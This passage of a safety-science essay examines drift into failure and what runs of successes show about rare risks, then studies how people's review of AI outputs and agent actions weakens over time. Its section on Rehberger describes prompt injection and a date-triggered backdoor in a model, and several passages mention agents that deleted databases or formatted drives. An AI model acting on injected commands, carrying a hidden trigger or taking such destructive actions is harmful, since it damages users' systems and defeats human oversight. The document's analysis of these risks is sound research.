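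Applied to safety, this means that someone could inspect each part or approve each decision separately and still miss the risk. The airline that operated Flight 261 greased its MD-80s every eight months, and the others did not suffer excessive wear. A long wait between end play checks does little harm if mechanics grease the nut properly. The danger came from combining the two long intervals. In 1987, one missed greasing would have left the nut without fresh grease for 1,000 flight hours, with an end play check due every 5,000. From 1996, it would have meant about 5,100 hours without fresh grease, with checks 9,550 hours apart. The NTSB found that extending the check interval "magnified" the effect of the longer greasing intervals.

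This supports a modest version of emergence, in which no one could see the combined risk from their own job. Dekker and his co-authors make the stronger claim that a complex system's behavior does not reduce to that of its components. Flight 261 is poor evidence for that claim. An engineer who saw both schedules could have worked out how they interacted, and the NTSB did so with ordinary methods. The aircraft also had a conventional weak point, a single nut with no other structure to take over if its threads failed.

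### Normalization, complacency and normal accidents

Dekker calls normalization of deviance a critical ingredient of drift, so the two overlap, but either can happen without the other. Alaska's planners had no deviation to recognize and accept, because each new interval became the approved one. A group can also normalize a single fault without drifting, if the fault never gets any worse.

Complacency is a lapse in attention, as when a person stops closely watching a machine that has usually been right. An organization can drift even when everyone in it works hard and pays attention. A mechanic who greases a jackscrew perfectly has no control over when the next greasing is due. Drift therefore needs a different remedy, since telling mechanics to take more care would not have shortened the interval between greasings.

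Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) traces accidents to a system's design and doesn't require the system to have declined over time. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant with both properties could have a normal accident in its first week, with all its safety margins intact. Drift, by contrast, takes time and can happen in quite simple systems. Perrow would probably have classed flight 261 as a component failure, because engineers knew in advance what would happen if the nut's threads gave way.

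### Was flight 261 drift or bad maintenance?

The definition of drift excludes accidents caused by one broken part or one bad decision. By that standard, the theory's best-known case does not clearly count as drift. The NTSB found no effective grease where the screw met the nut, although the last scheduled greasing was only four months earlier. It concluded that mechanics had missed or botched that greasing and probably others. Boeing estimated that the job took about 4.5 person-hours, but the mechanic who last did it thought it took about an hour. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* adds that the nut's grease passage was plugged with dry residue. NTSB member John Goglia called it "a maintenance accident…more pure than any others", according to Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *From C-Check to Tragedy*.

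The NTSB's finding combines both explanations. It named insufficient lubrication as the cause of the wear and listed the two longer intervals, and the FAA's approval of them, as contributing factors. Mechanics have always made occasional mistakes. With greasing every 500 hours, another mechanic would have serviced the part within weeks. The case can show that drift removed the organization's tolerance for an ordinary mistake, but little more.

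### Hindsight

Anyone who knows that an accident happened can pick out the decisions that led to it and leave out the others. A post on the SafetyRisk blog, *fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, argues that the word "drift" encourages this hindsight bias. Dekker and colleagues criticize investigators for assuming that they can trace an accident's causes backward, so by their own standards their work is open to the same objection.

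Dekker's retelling of flight 261 makes the drift look steadier and steeper than the records show. He says the greasing interval rose from 700 to 1,000 flight hours in 1987, whereas the NTSB's records show that the airline cut it to 500 that year. He also gives the first interval between end play checks as 2,500 hours, when the first on record was 5,000. These may be simple slips, but the first leaves out the only step toward safety, and the second makes the interval between checks appear to have grown nearly fourfold when it less than doubled.

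Even by the corrected figures, the airline's lubrication interval grew fivefold between 1987 and 1996. The airline recorded its intervals at the time, so knowing that flight 261 crashed does not affect our view of that increase. Hindsight does much more to distort judgments about where the safety limit was. Nobody in 1996 knew how long a nut could go without grease, and the good condition of the rest of the fleet suggests that 2,550 hours was not in itself too long.

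The airline could also tighten its maintenance when it saw damage, which does not fit a story of steady decline. When it lengthened its heavy maintenance checks in 1996, it reviewed the history of five aircraft and found two greasing tasks, on wing doors and elevator hinges, that could not wait that long. It put both on shorter schedules. The jackscrew had no history of damage, and the NTSB criticized the airline and the FAA for apparently treating that as a reason to extend its check. This fits Dekker's feedback imbalance better than it fits a general slide toward danger.

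### Cases chosen because they failed

The standard cases of drift are all disasters. If most organizations relax their rules in small steps and nearly all of them avoid disaster, finding such steps before an accident explains very little. Alaska Airlines had the second-longest interval between end play checks among operators of the DC-9 family. The operator with the longest interval does not appear in the textbooks as an example of drift.

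*A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020) argues more broadly that safety science is stagnating for lack of empirical progress. It proposes that researchers mainly study ordinary work instead of accidents. To study drift this way, they would have to follow many organizations from before anyone knew which would fail, and record how often safety margins shrink, hold steady or recover.

Rahmandad and Repenning (2016), in *Capability erosion dynamics*, compared two software development organizations that had similar technology and structures but whose capabilities diverged. To explain the difference, they built a simulation and found what they call the adaptation trap. Well-meaning managers adjust the workload a little at a time in search of the best level, but this systematically overloads their organization until its capabilities erode.

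An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A manager raises a team's workload by 5%, and the team delivers 5% more that quarter. To keep up, the programmers put off testing and training, which lowers the team's capability by 1% a quarter. Output stays above its old level for a year, and the manager concludes that the change worked. After five quarters, output is just below where it began (1.05 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.999). The manager sees that the team is behind and may well raise the workload again.

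Two organizations are a small sample, and losing the ability to write good software is not the same as having an accident. But one of them took a different path, which allows a comparison that accident reports cannot provide.

### Can drift be wrong?

One objection to the theory of drift is that it fits every outcome and so explains none. A believer can find small steps before any accident, and can say that an organization without an accident has not drifted far enough yet. Dekker invites this objection when he writes that "all open systems are continually adrift inside their safety envelopes." His five features have the same problem. Almost every company is short of money, changes gradually, is still affected by old decisions, uses technology that behaves unexpectedly and answers to some regulator, so an inspector could not use the five features to decide which airline to worry about.

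*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen's diagram of boundaries and pressures into a system dynamics model, which calculates how quantities that affect one another change over time. In the simulations, pressure to improve performance moved the organization toward the boundary of acceptable performance, as Rasmussen had described. This shows that his assumptions are enough to produce drift, but not that real organizations meet them, and a model designed to reproduce a pattern is weak evidence that the pattern exists. Simulation does make the theory more exact, because a modeler has to state how strong each pressure is and how late the warnings arrive. Other researchers can then measure those things in a real company. Rahmandad and Repenning also used their model to work out when erosion is likely, which implies conditions under which it is not.

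Rasmussen's version is falsifiable if researchers define the safety margin in advance and measure it. It predicts that margins will shrink where cost pressure is strong and people cannot see the boundary, and that they will shrink less where people can see it. If margins held up equally well over several years in both kinds of organization, Rasmussen would be wrong about what causes the drift, whether or not any of the organizations had an accident.

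## Why a run of successes says little about rare failures

People who cannot see how much safety margin they have left usually judge risk by past outcomes. If nothing has gone wrong, they conclude that the risk is low and that they can relax a precaution. Feynman found this reasoning in NASA's flight readiness reviews, where officials often accepted a risk because an earlier shuttle had flown with it and returned. He also noticed that the criteria for flying gradually became less strict.

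A run of successes can mislead people into thinking a precaution is unnecessary. Failures may have happened without anyone noticing or counting them. The record may be too short to show that the risk is low, or it may come from conditions that no longer hold. And if the risk really is low, the precaution may be the reason. AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, says people who have never had a serious accident come to feel that they are snapping their fingers to keep away elephants that aren't there. They may be right that the precaution is unnecessary, but their record would look the same if the precaution were preventing accidents.

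### What 24 safe flights could show

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability *p* on every use, and that one result has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would turn up by luck less than one time in twenty. After 300 uses without a failure the bound is about 1%, and after 30 it is still about 10%.

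The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch, which gives an exact upper bound of 11.7% on the failure rate. The record alone could not rule out the loss of one shuttle in every nine flights. For someone who knows nothing else about the system, an old rule of Laplace's puts the best guess lower, at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* safe flights, or just under 4%. NASA had declared the shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches, when the upper bound was 53%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*.

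Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and 99.98% if the managers were. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely before the first launch should therefore have given the managers' figure a probability of only 56% after the twenty-fourth. To support the managers' figure with flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe ones, or one a day for some 820 years. The shuttle program ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

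Earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets were better evidence than the shuttle's own short record. Of nearly 2,900 such flights, 121 had failed. Feynman allowed for early design errors and put the failure rate for mature rockets at about 1 in 50, or perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. The shuttle had two of these rockets, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials rejected the comparison because the earlier rockets carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

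He also used failures that had not destroyed anything. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Although failures had become less frequent, he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At about 500 seconds per mission, that is a 1 in 500 chance per engine per flight. His estimate is rough, but it uses evidence that a count of safe flights leaves out.

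The managers may have erred partly by not adding up the risks of individual parts. The Los Angeles Times article cites a report that the shuttle Discovery had 1,232 parts, any one of which could end a mission if it failed. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail was 1.22%. A manager who correctly estimated the risk for each part but used that figure for the whole shuttle would have been wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

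### When the odds change between trials

The 3/*n* bound applies to the next use only if that use resembles the earlier ones. Suppose a law firm has thoroughly checked 3,000 AI summaries of leases and found no errors. The bound is 0.1%, but only for leases. If the firm then gives the same system merger agreements, it has no record for that work, and after 30 error-free summaries the bound is about 10%. Much the same happens if the vendor replaces the model, even if the product's name and interface stay the same. The old record may still be a useful hint, but how useful depends on how similar the two models are, which the firm usually can't find out.

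NASA faced a similar question about the shuttle's flight software, the part of the program that Feynman most admired. An independent group tested every release as a hostile customer would, and had found unexpected errors only about six times. Managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the program. Feynman objected that each new payload brought changes to the code, and that a small change in one part could upset another. He advised NASA to save money by requesting fewer changes rather than by reducing the testing.

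Sometimes successes themselves change the odds of failure. In Starbuck and Milliken's account of fine-tuning, people respond to good results by trimming the system a little further. Each success then makes them more confident in a system that has become less safe. Suppose the risk of failure starts at 1 in 1,000, and each success encourages a saving that raises the risk by a tenth. After 24 successes the risk is about 1 in 100, but the chance of getting that far without a failure is still over 90%. By the 45th trial, a failure is more likely than not to have happened.

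### Near misses that people count as successes

How clean a record looks depends on what people count as a failure. Under the usual FAA practice, a crack in an engine's turbine blade was a failure, and engineers certified an engine for a given running time only after two samples had run twice that long without a failure. After the shuttle's fuel pumps developed cracked blades, NASA limited the blades to the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, which was when the earliest of those cracks had appeared. This removed the safety factor of two. The argument for accepting the limit was that only a broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition, Feynman noted, no engine had failed yet. He granted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights, but the new definition did not make the blades any stronger.

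A near miss, an event that could have become an accident but was stopped by luck or a last defense, is also open to interpretation. In the first experiment of *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose project failed. An organization that judges people this way will sometimes promote them because they were lucky.

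Other experiments tested how near misses affect the next decision. Participants ran a simulated space mission day by day on a computer and saw estimates of possible wheel damage. In one version, everyone saw the same failure data, but only the near-miss group read an extra final paragraph about earlier near misses (Dillon and Tinsley, online supplement). People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

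Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and found that participants' felt risk had dropped, even if they did not necessarily think failure had become less probable. The researchers concluded that updating estimates on new evidence, as a good statistician would, did not fully explain the result. If so, showing a manager the 3/*n* bound may not be enough, since the manager may accept the number and still feel safe.

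Expertise doesn't seem to protect people. Newswise reports that in a later study by the same researchers, specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters chose less insurance after a near miss, as members of the public did, and some chose none. These choices were hypothetical, and the evidence from real hazards is mixed. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who escaped a flood by luck later let their insurance lapse. But a study that Dillon describes in *Close encounters* looked at South Carolina residents who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, only for it to miss the state. The wasted trip played only a minor role in their decisions about Hurricane Fran later that year.

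How people describe a near miss explains some of this variation. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes between seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur and seeing it as one that almost did. People who take the first view "illegitimately underestimate the danger" of later hazards, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Dillon calls such an event a resilient near miss, because it seems to show that the system can withstand hazards. When people learn about the harm it nearly caused, it becomes a vulnerable near miss, and they become more willing to take precautions.

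Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer database and an engineer restores it from the previous night's backup. The incident report could accurately record only a full recovery within an hour, or it could add that the backup had failed on two other nights that week. Readers of the shorter report will probably conclude that the backups work.

### How lighter review improves its own record

If NASA had relaxed its reviews and lost a shuttle, everyone would have known. When an organization relaxes human review of AI outputs, errors can go unnoticed, because the review that stops them is often also the only way to count them.

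Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs a month, of which 20 are wrong. At first, reviewers check all of them and catch 80% of the errors. Their manager sees a low error rate and has them check only a quarter of the outputs. Those 250 outputs contain about five errors, and the reviewers, who now expect to find few, catch 40% of them.

| | Full review | Lighter review |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | 1,000 | 250 |
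| Errors among all outputs | 20 | 20 |
| Share of errors caught in checked outputs | 80% | 40% |
| Errors found | 16 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 18 |

The AI has not improved, but the monthly report now shows 2 errors, down from 16, while the number of errors that reach customers has risen from 4 to 18. A careful manager might divide the reported errors by the number of outputs checked, which gives 1.6% before and 0.8% after. That corrects for the smaller sample but not for the reviewers' lower catch rate, so the AI's error rate still appears to have halved.

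Managers then use the better figures to justify another cut in review. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a month and 2% of them contain errors. If reviewers check a tenth of the outputs and catch a fifth of the errors among them, they will find no errors in about two months out of three. A manager who applies the 3/*n* rule to all 1,000 outputs after such a month will put the error rate below 0.3%. The correct *n* is the number of outputs checked multiplied by the share of errors that a reviewer would catch. Here that is 100 × 0.2, or 20, so the upper bound is 15%.

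The figures are invented, and it would take experiments to show how far reviewers' attention falls with experience. But the effect doesn't depend on inattention. If the reviewers in the lighter scheme still caught 80% of the errors they came across, they would find 4 and miss 16, and the record would look four times better.

### Rehberger and Willison on attacks that have not happened

A run of successes is even weaker evidence of safety when someone is trying to cause the failure. The security researcher Johann Rehberger made this case about AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. Language models do not follow their instructions reliably, and attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, hiding commands in a web page or email that the agent will read. Rehberger argues that designers should therefore treat a model's output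 as untrusted and put access checks between it and anything important. Many designers instead let agents act on the output directly. Because this usually goes well, companies become less careful or drop human review altogether. In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

The mathematics supports him, because the 3/*n* bound holds only if failures occur by chance and trials are independent. An attacker chooses when to strike, and many products rely on the same few models, so an attack that works on one will often work on others. In one of Rehberger's scenarios, somebody plants a backdoor in a model during training, and it activates only on certain dates. Until the first of those dates, a million users could each report a perfect record, and their combined reports would provide no evidence about the backdoor.

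As evidence that trouble has begun, Rehberger mentions agents that formatted hard drives, opened random issues on the code-sharing site GitHub and wiped a production database. These incidents show that agents make damaging mistakes, but showing that companies have become less careful would require comparing their controls over several years. He also uses Vaughan's term more broadly than she did, for over-reliance on AI outputs in general. The vendors are the case closest to hers, because they warn customers that an agent may compromise their computers and sell it anyway. They have recognized the deviation and accepted it, while a user who clicks "approve" without reading has only formed a habit.

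Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote in response to the essay that he had long wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before a headline-grabbing case caused real economic harm (Willison, 2025). Rehberger argues that companies mistake their luck for security. Willison's question raises the less hopeful possibility that they might understand the weakness well and still wait for somebody to lose money, in which case a better grasp of statistics would change little.

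A more innocent explanation for the lack of costly attacks is that defenses work or that criminals have easier ways to make money. Rehberger points to a steady stream of published demonstrations, which counts against the idea that defenses work. Like the erosion on an O-ring, a demonstration reveals a weakness whether or not any harm has followed. It can't show how often criminals will exploit the weakness, so it supports fixing the weakness more strongly than any forecast of losses.

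### When it is right to relax a check

An organization that never relaxed a check would also be ignoring evidence. Reviewers have limited time, and rereading reliable outputs leaves less of it for unreliable ones. Whether a good record justifies less review depends largely on how much harm an error would do.

Suppose that checking an output takes $5 of staff time and catches 80% of errors. If an error costs $200 to fix later, checking a wrong output saves $160 on average, so checking pays for itself only if more than 1 output in 32 is wrong. By the 3/*n* rule, 96 thoroughly checked outputs without an error are enough to put the rate below that, and the organization can reasonably stop checking every output. If an error costs $1 million, the break-even rate is 1 in 160,000, and the organization would need 480,000 such outputs to justify the same decision. Few organizations will ever have a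 record that long, so they need some other reason to believe that the system is safe, or a way to make the mistake less expensive, such as letting an agent draft payments without giving it access to the bank account.

The record also has to come from a method that would have found the failures. The Swedish breast-screening trial met this condition because it counted cancers found between screenings, including ones that both the radiologists and the software had missed. It also compared lighter reading with full reading over the same period, so the researchers did not have to guess what would happen without the second reader. A company can do something similar on a small scale by having a specialist check a random sample of outputs from scratch, and by continuing these checks after it relaxes routine review. If the model or the task changes, the sample will be the first place the difference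 can show up.

Understanding why a system fails can partly make up for a short record. At the time of the Challenger inquiry, the FAA was considering a looser rule on turbine blades that would give credit for the time a crack takes to grow into a break. According to Feynman, the FAA would have allowed this only after careful analysis with known models, within a known range of experience and with thoroughly tested materials. The shuttle's engines met none of those conditions. An organization that uses AI usually cannot predict which outputs will be wrong, so it depends more on counting errors than an engine maker does.

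## How people's checking of AI outputs changes with experience

The example of lighter review assumed that reviewers who expect few errors catch a smaller share of them. Psychologists have measured such drops in detection since the early 1990s, first in flight simulators, and researchers now also have records of people reviewing AI agents' work over several months. People tend to check an automated system less as they gain experience with it, but it is harder to establish whether they are wrong to do so.

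### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. It differs from automation bias, the tendency to give a system's output too much weight when making a decision. A radiologist is complacent if she only glances at mammograms that software scored as low risk. She shows automation bias if she studies a shadow, judges it harmless and recalls the patient anyway because the software marked it.

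Complacency and automation bias are hard to tell apart when the software fails to mark a tumor and the radiologist misses it too. The radiologist may not have looked, or may have seen the tumor and been reassured by the missing mark. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats them as overlapping effects in which attention plays the central role. Both occur in experts as well as novices. According to the review, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

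### Gauges in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while software monitored four gauges.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an early report on this research, describes the procedure for 24 participants. Sixteen malfunctions appeared on the gauges in every ten-minute block. The software caught and corrected most of them, and the participant had to spot the rest and press a key. For one group, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

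After about 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability was missing far more of the software's failures than the group with changing reliability. The changing group caught over 80% of them after the fourth block, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. Software that steadily missed nearly half of the malfunctions made people as inattentive as software that steadily missed one in eight. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the other group.

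The experimenters had told both groups to concentrate on the flying and the fuel, so participants who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions, but this can't explain the gap between the groups. When watching the gauges was the only task, people did it very well however reliable the software was. Complacency appeared only when participants had other work competing for their attention, as most people who review AI outputs do.

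### Code reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how people on GitHub reviewed pull requests from AI agents over about seven months of 2025, a period of ordinary work that a two-hour simulator session can't reproduce. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which somebody reviews before it becomes part of the project. The data covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. The researchers compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

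| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The rise in approvals is smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when the earlier half of each person's reviews is compared with the later half. About 52% of reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often and the rest did not change. Even in the latest tenth of reviews, about half only commented on the code without approving it or asking for changes, so these reviewers were not approving everything they saw.

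Reviewers did not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues compared reviews of human-written and agent-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human-written requests and 30.7% of those from agents. By June, the approval rate for human-written requests had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. This comparison pools all reviewers and does not follow each person over time.

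Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, partly because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. They argue that reviewers who trusted the agents for good reason would approve more code while still inspecting it just as closely. But reviewers often comment because they have found a fault, so the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely they inspect the code. If the agents had started to write better code, even a perfectly attentive reviewer would have approved more of it and commented less.

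The study did not measure code quality directly, and the agents received updates during 2025, so the researchers tried to account for possible changes in quality indirectly. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so reviewers were not simply seeing easier work. People who reviewed several agents became more lenient toward three of them by similar amounts (8.7 to 9.8 percentage points). The number of reviews a person had done also predicted approval better than the date did.

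None of this rules out the possibility that the code improved. Several agents could have improved at the same time, and a short change can be as bad as a long one. Each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate, especially for people with only a dozen or so reviews. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, in which case their experience made the code better.

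### From approving each step to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code from late 2025. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40%.

Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. Users who approve every command can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Those who have turned off the prompts watch the agent work and step in when it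 goes in the wrong direction.

It can be sensible for users to stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and interrupt it when something goes wrong. An agent that takes a hundred actions would otherwise ask a hundred questions, most of them trivial, and the user might lose sight of whether the overall plan made sense. But an interruption comes after the action has started. If an agent is deleting the wrong folders, interrupting it can save the second folder but not the first, and only if somebody is looking at the screen.

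The rise in interruptions is also limited evidence of careful supervision, because users interrupted for different reasons. In about a third of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. The study included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions did so within a few months. These very heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

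The approval prompts that experienced users turn off may not have protected them much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. That rate could be appropriate if nearly all the commands are safe, so Anthropic also tested how people respond to a dangerous one. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

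The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. People who click quickly also get through more prompts, which may account for some of the decline within a session. Still, even at the early rate, about five in six approved a command they should have refused. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because they already have an opinion on what the plan covers.

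### Why people check less

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. The interviewees checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time and when the AI had done well before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some skipped checks deliberately, while others realized they hadn't checked only when something went wrong, as when one user's AI cited an article that did not exist.

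The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, contained a defect that made an automatic check fail in two others, and contained a silent defect, which the check did not detect, in the remaining two. For example, one program was meant to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Participants knew that the automatic check covered only basic functions.

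Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it and rated their confidence, 79% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant went beyond the required automatic check, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Neither was likely to reveal the missing refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have shown the error at once. In five cases, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but did not recognize it.

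A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but a single success may have undone much of this effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible defect, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because only six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

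After the first three tasks, participants got feedback on their solutions, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They aimed their checks better in the second round and understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Some of this improvement may have come from practice at the tasks rather than from the feedback.

### Can people lose the ability to check?

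In the same experiment, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If relying on AI erodes programming skill, people will become worse at checking its output however hard they try. One interviewee already felt that their coding was "getting rusty".

The best-known evidence of this loss of skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. On days when the software was off, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the software arrived. The difference of six percentage points (95%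 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study compared two periods of about three months and did not assign doctors at random to use AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had grown from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload may explain the fall in adenoma detection (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

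A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before AI and in 27.2% afterward. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

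The trial weakens the case for lasting deskilling but does not refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall of about five percentage points. The trial also counted larger polyps, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. Pedersen and colleagues stress that, unlike the doctors in the trial, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. They suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, it looks more like complacency carried over from one day to the next than a lost skill.

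Other studies also provide little evidence of a general decline. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not fall over three years, although doctors may improve over that time for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with AI later performed better in their own colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. This evidence is too limited to support confident claims that AI makes experts worse at their jobs, in medicine or in programming.

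### Justified trust, overload or habituation

People who check less may be responding correctly to a system that has improved. Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In an interview on Willison's blog, a member of the Claude Code team says she read every permission prompt closely in an early version and often refused, but delegated more as the models got better. Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, but this could also be because people gave the agent different work or looked less hard for bugs.

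Another possibility is that reviewers still see the need to check but don't have time. In the flight simulator, people monitored the gauges well when they had nothing else to do, which supports this explanation. On GitHub, the median wait between an agent opening a pull request and a reviewer reviewing it grew from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, which suggests a growing backlog. But reviewers who are short of time should also approve human-written code more readily, and approvals of that code went down.

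Habituation means that a response weakens through repetition, whether or not the risk has changed. It could explain why the testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command after 50 prompts, even though the command was no safer by then. It is also consistent with the simulator results, where two groups had the same workload and the one with steadier automation missed more. However, fatigue may explain some of the testers' decline, and a reviewer can be both habituated and overloaded.

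Justified trust probably explains much of why people hand over more work to AI. It does not explain why people who set out to check code, and felt sure they had checked it, missed most of the silent defects.

None of these studies counted the real faults that experienced reviewers missed and that later caused trouble. If reviewers' trust is justified, the number of serious faults per approved change should hold steady or fall as approvals rise, for work of similar difficulty. If it rises, reviewers have relaxed too far. An organization could find out why by giving a random half of them a much shorter queue. Overloaded reviewers would start catching the faults again, while habituated ones would mostly keep missing them. Planting known faults is a quicker way to measure how much reviewers catch, but it can't show on its own that their trust is misplaced, because a reviewer who correctly expects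 almost no serious faults will miss planted ones too.

### How a habit becomes a norm

A reviewer can go back to careful checking after a bad experience, but this becomes much harder once the organization has planned around quicker checks. For example, a team of ten reviewers might handle 150 changes a day and spend 20 minutes on each, which is five hours of work per person. After some months they need only ten minutes per change and finish in half the time. Their manager sees idle reviewers and no complaints, and moves five of them to other work. The remaining five again review for five hours a day. Anyone who wanted to spend 20 minutes on each change would now need ten hours a day.

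The reviewers in this example drifted into ten-minute reviews without anyone deciding that ten minutes was enough, and their manager assumed the job took only that long. Once a team promises release dates based on the faster pace, a careful reviewer delays everyone else, as car workers did when they stopped the line at NUMMI. New employees learn that a ten-minute review is normal and have no earlier practice to compare it with.

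Software settings can turn a habit into a norm more quickly. According to Anthropic, by mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its permission prompts or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. On August 14, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on individual and team plans so that an automated check reviews each action instead of the user. Users who had already chosen a default could keep it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

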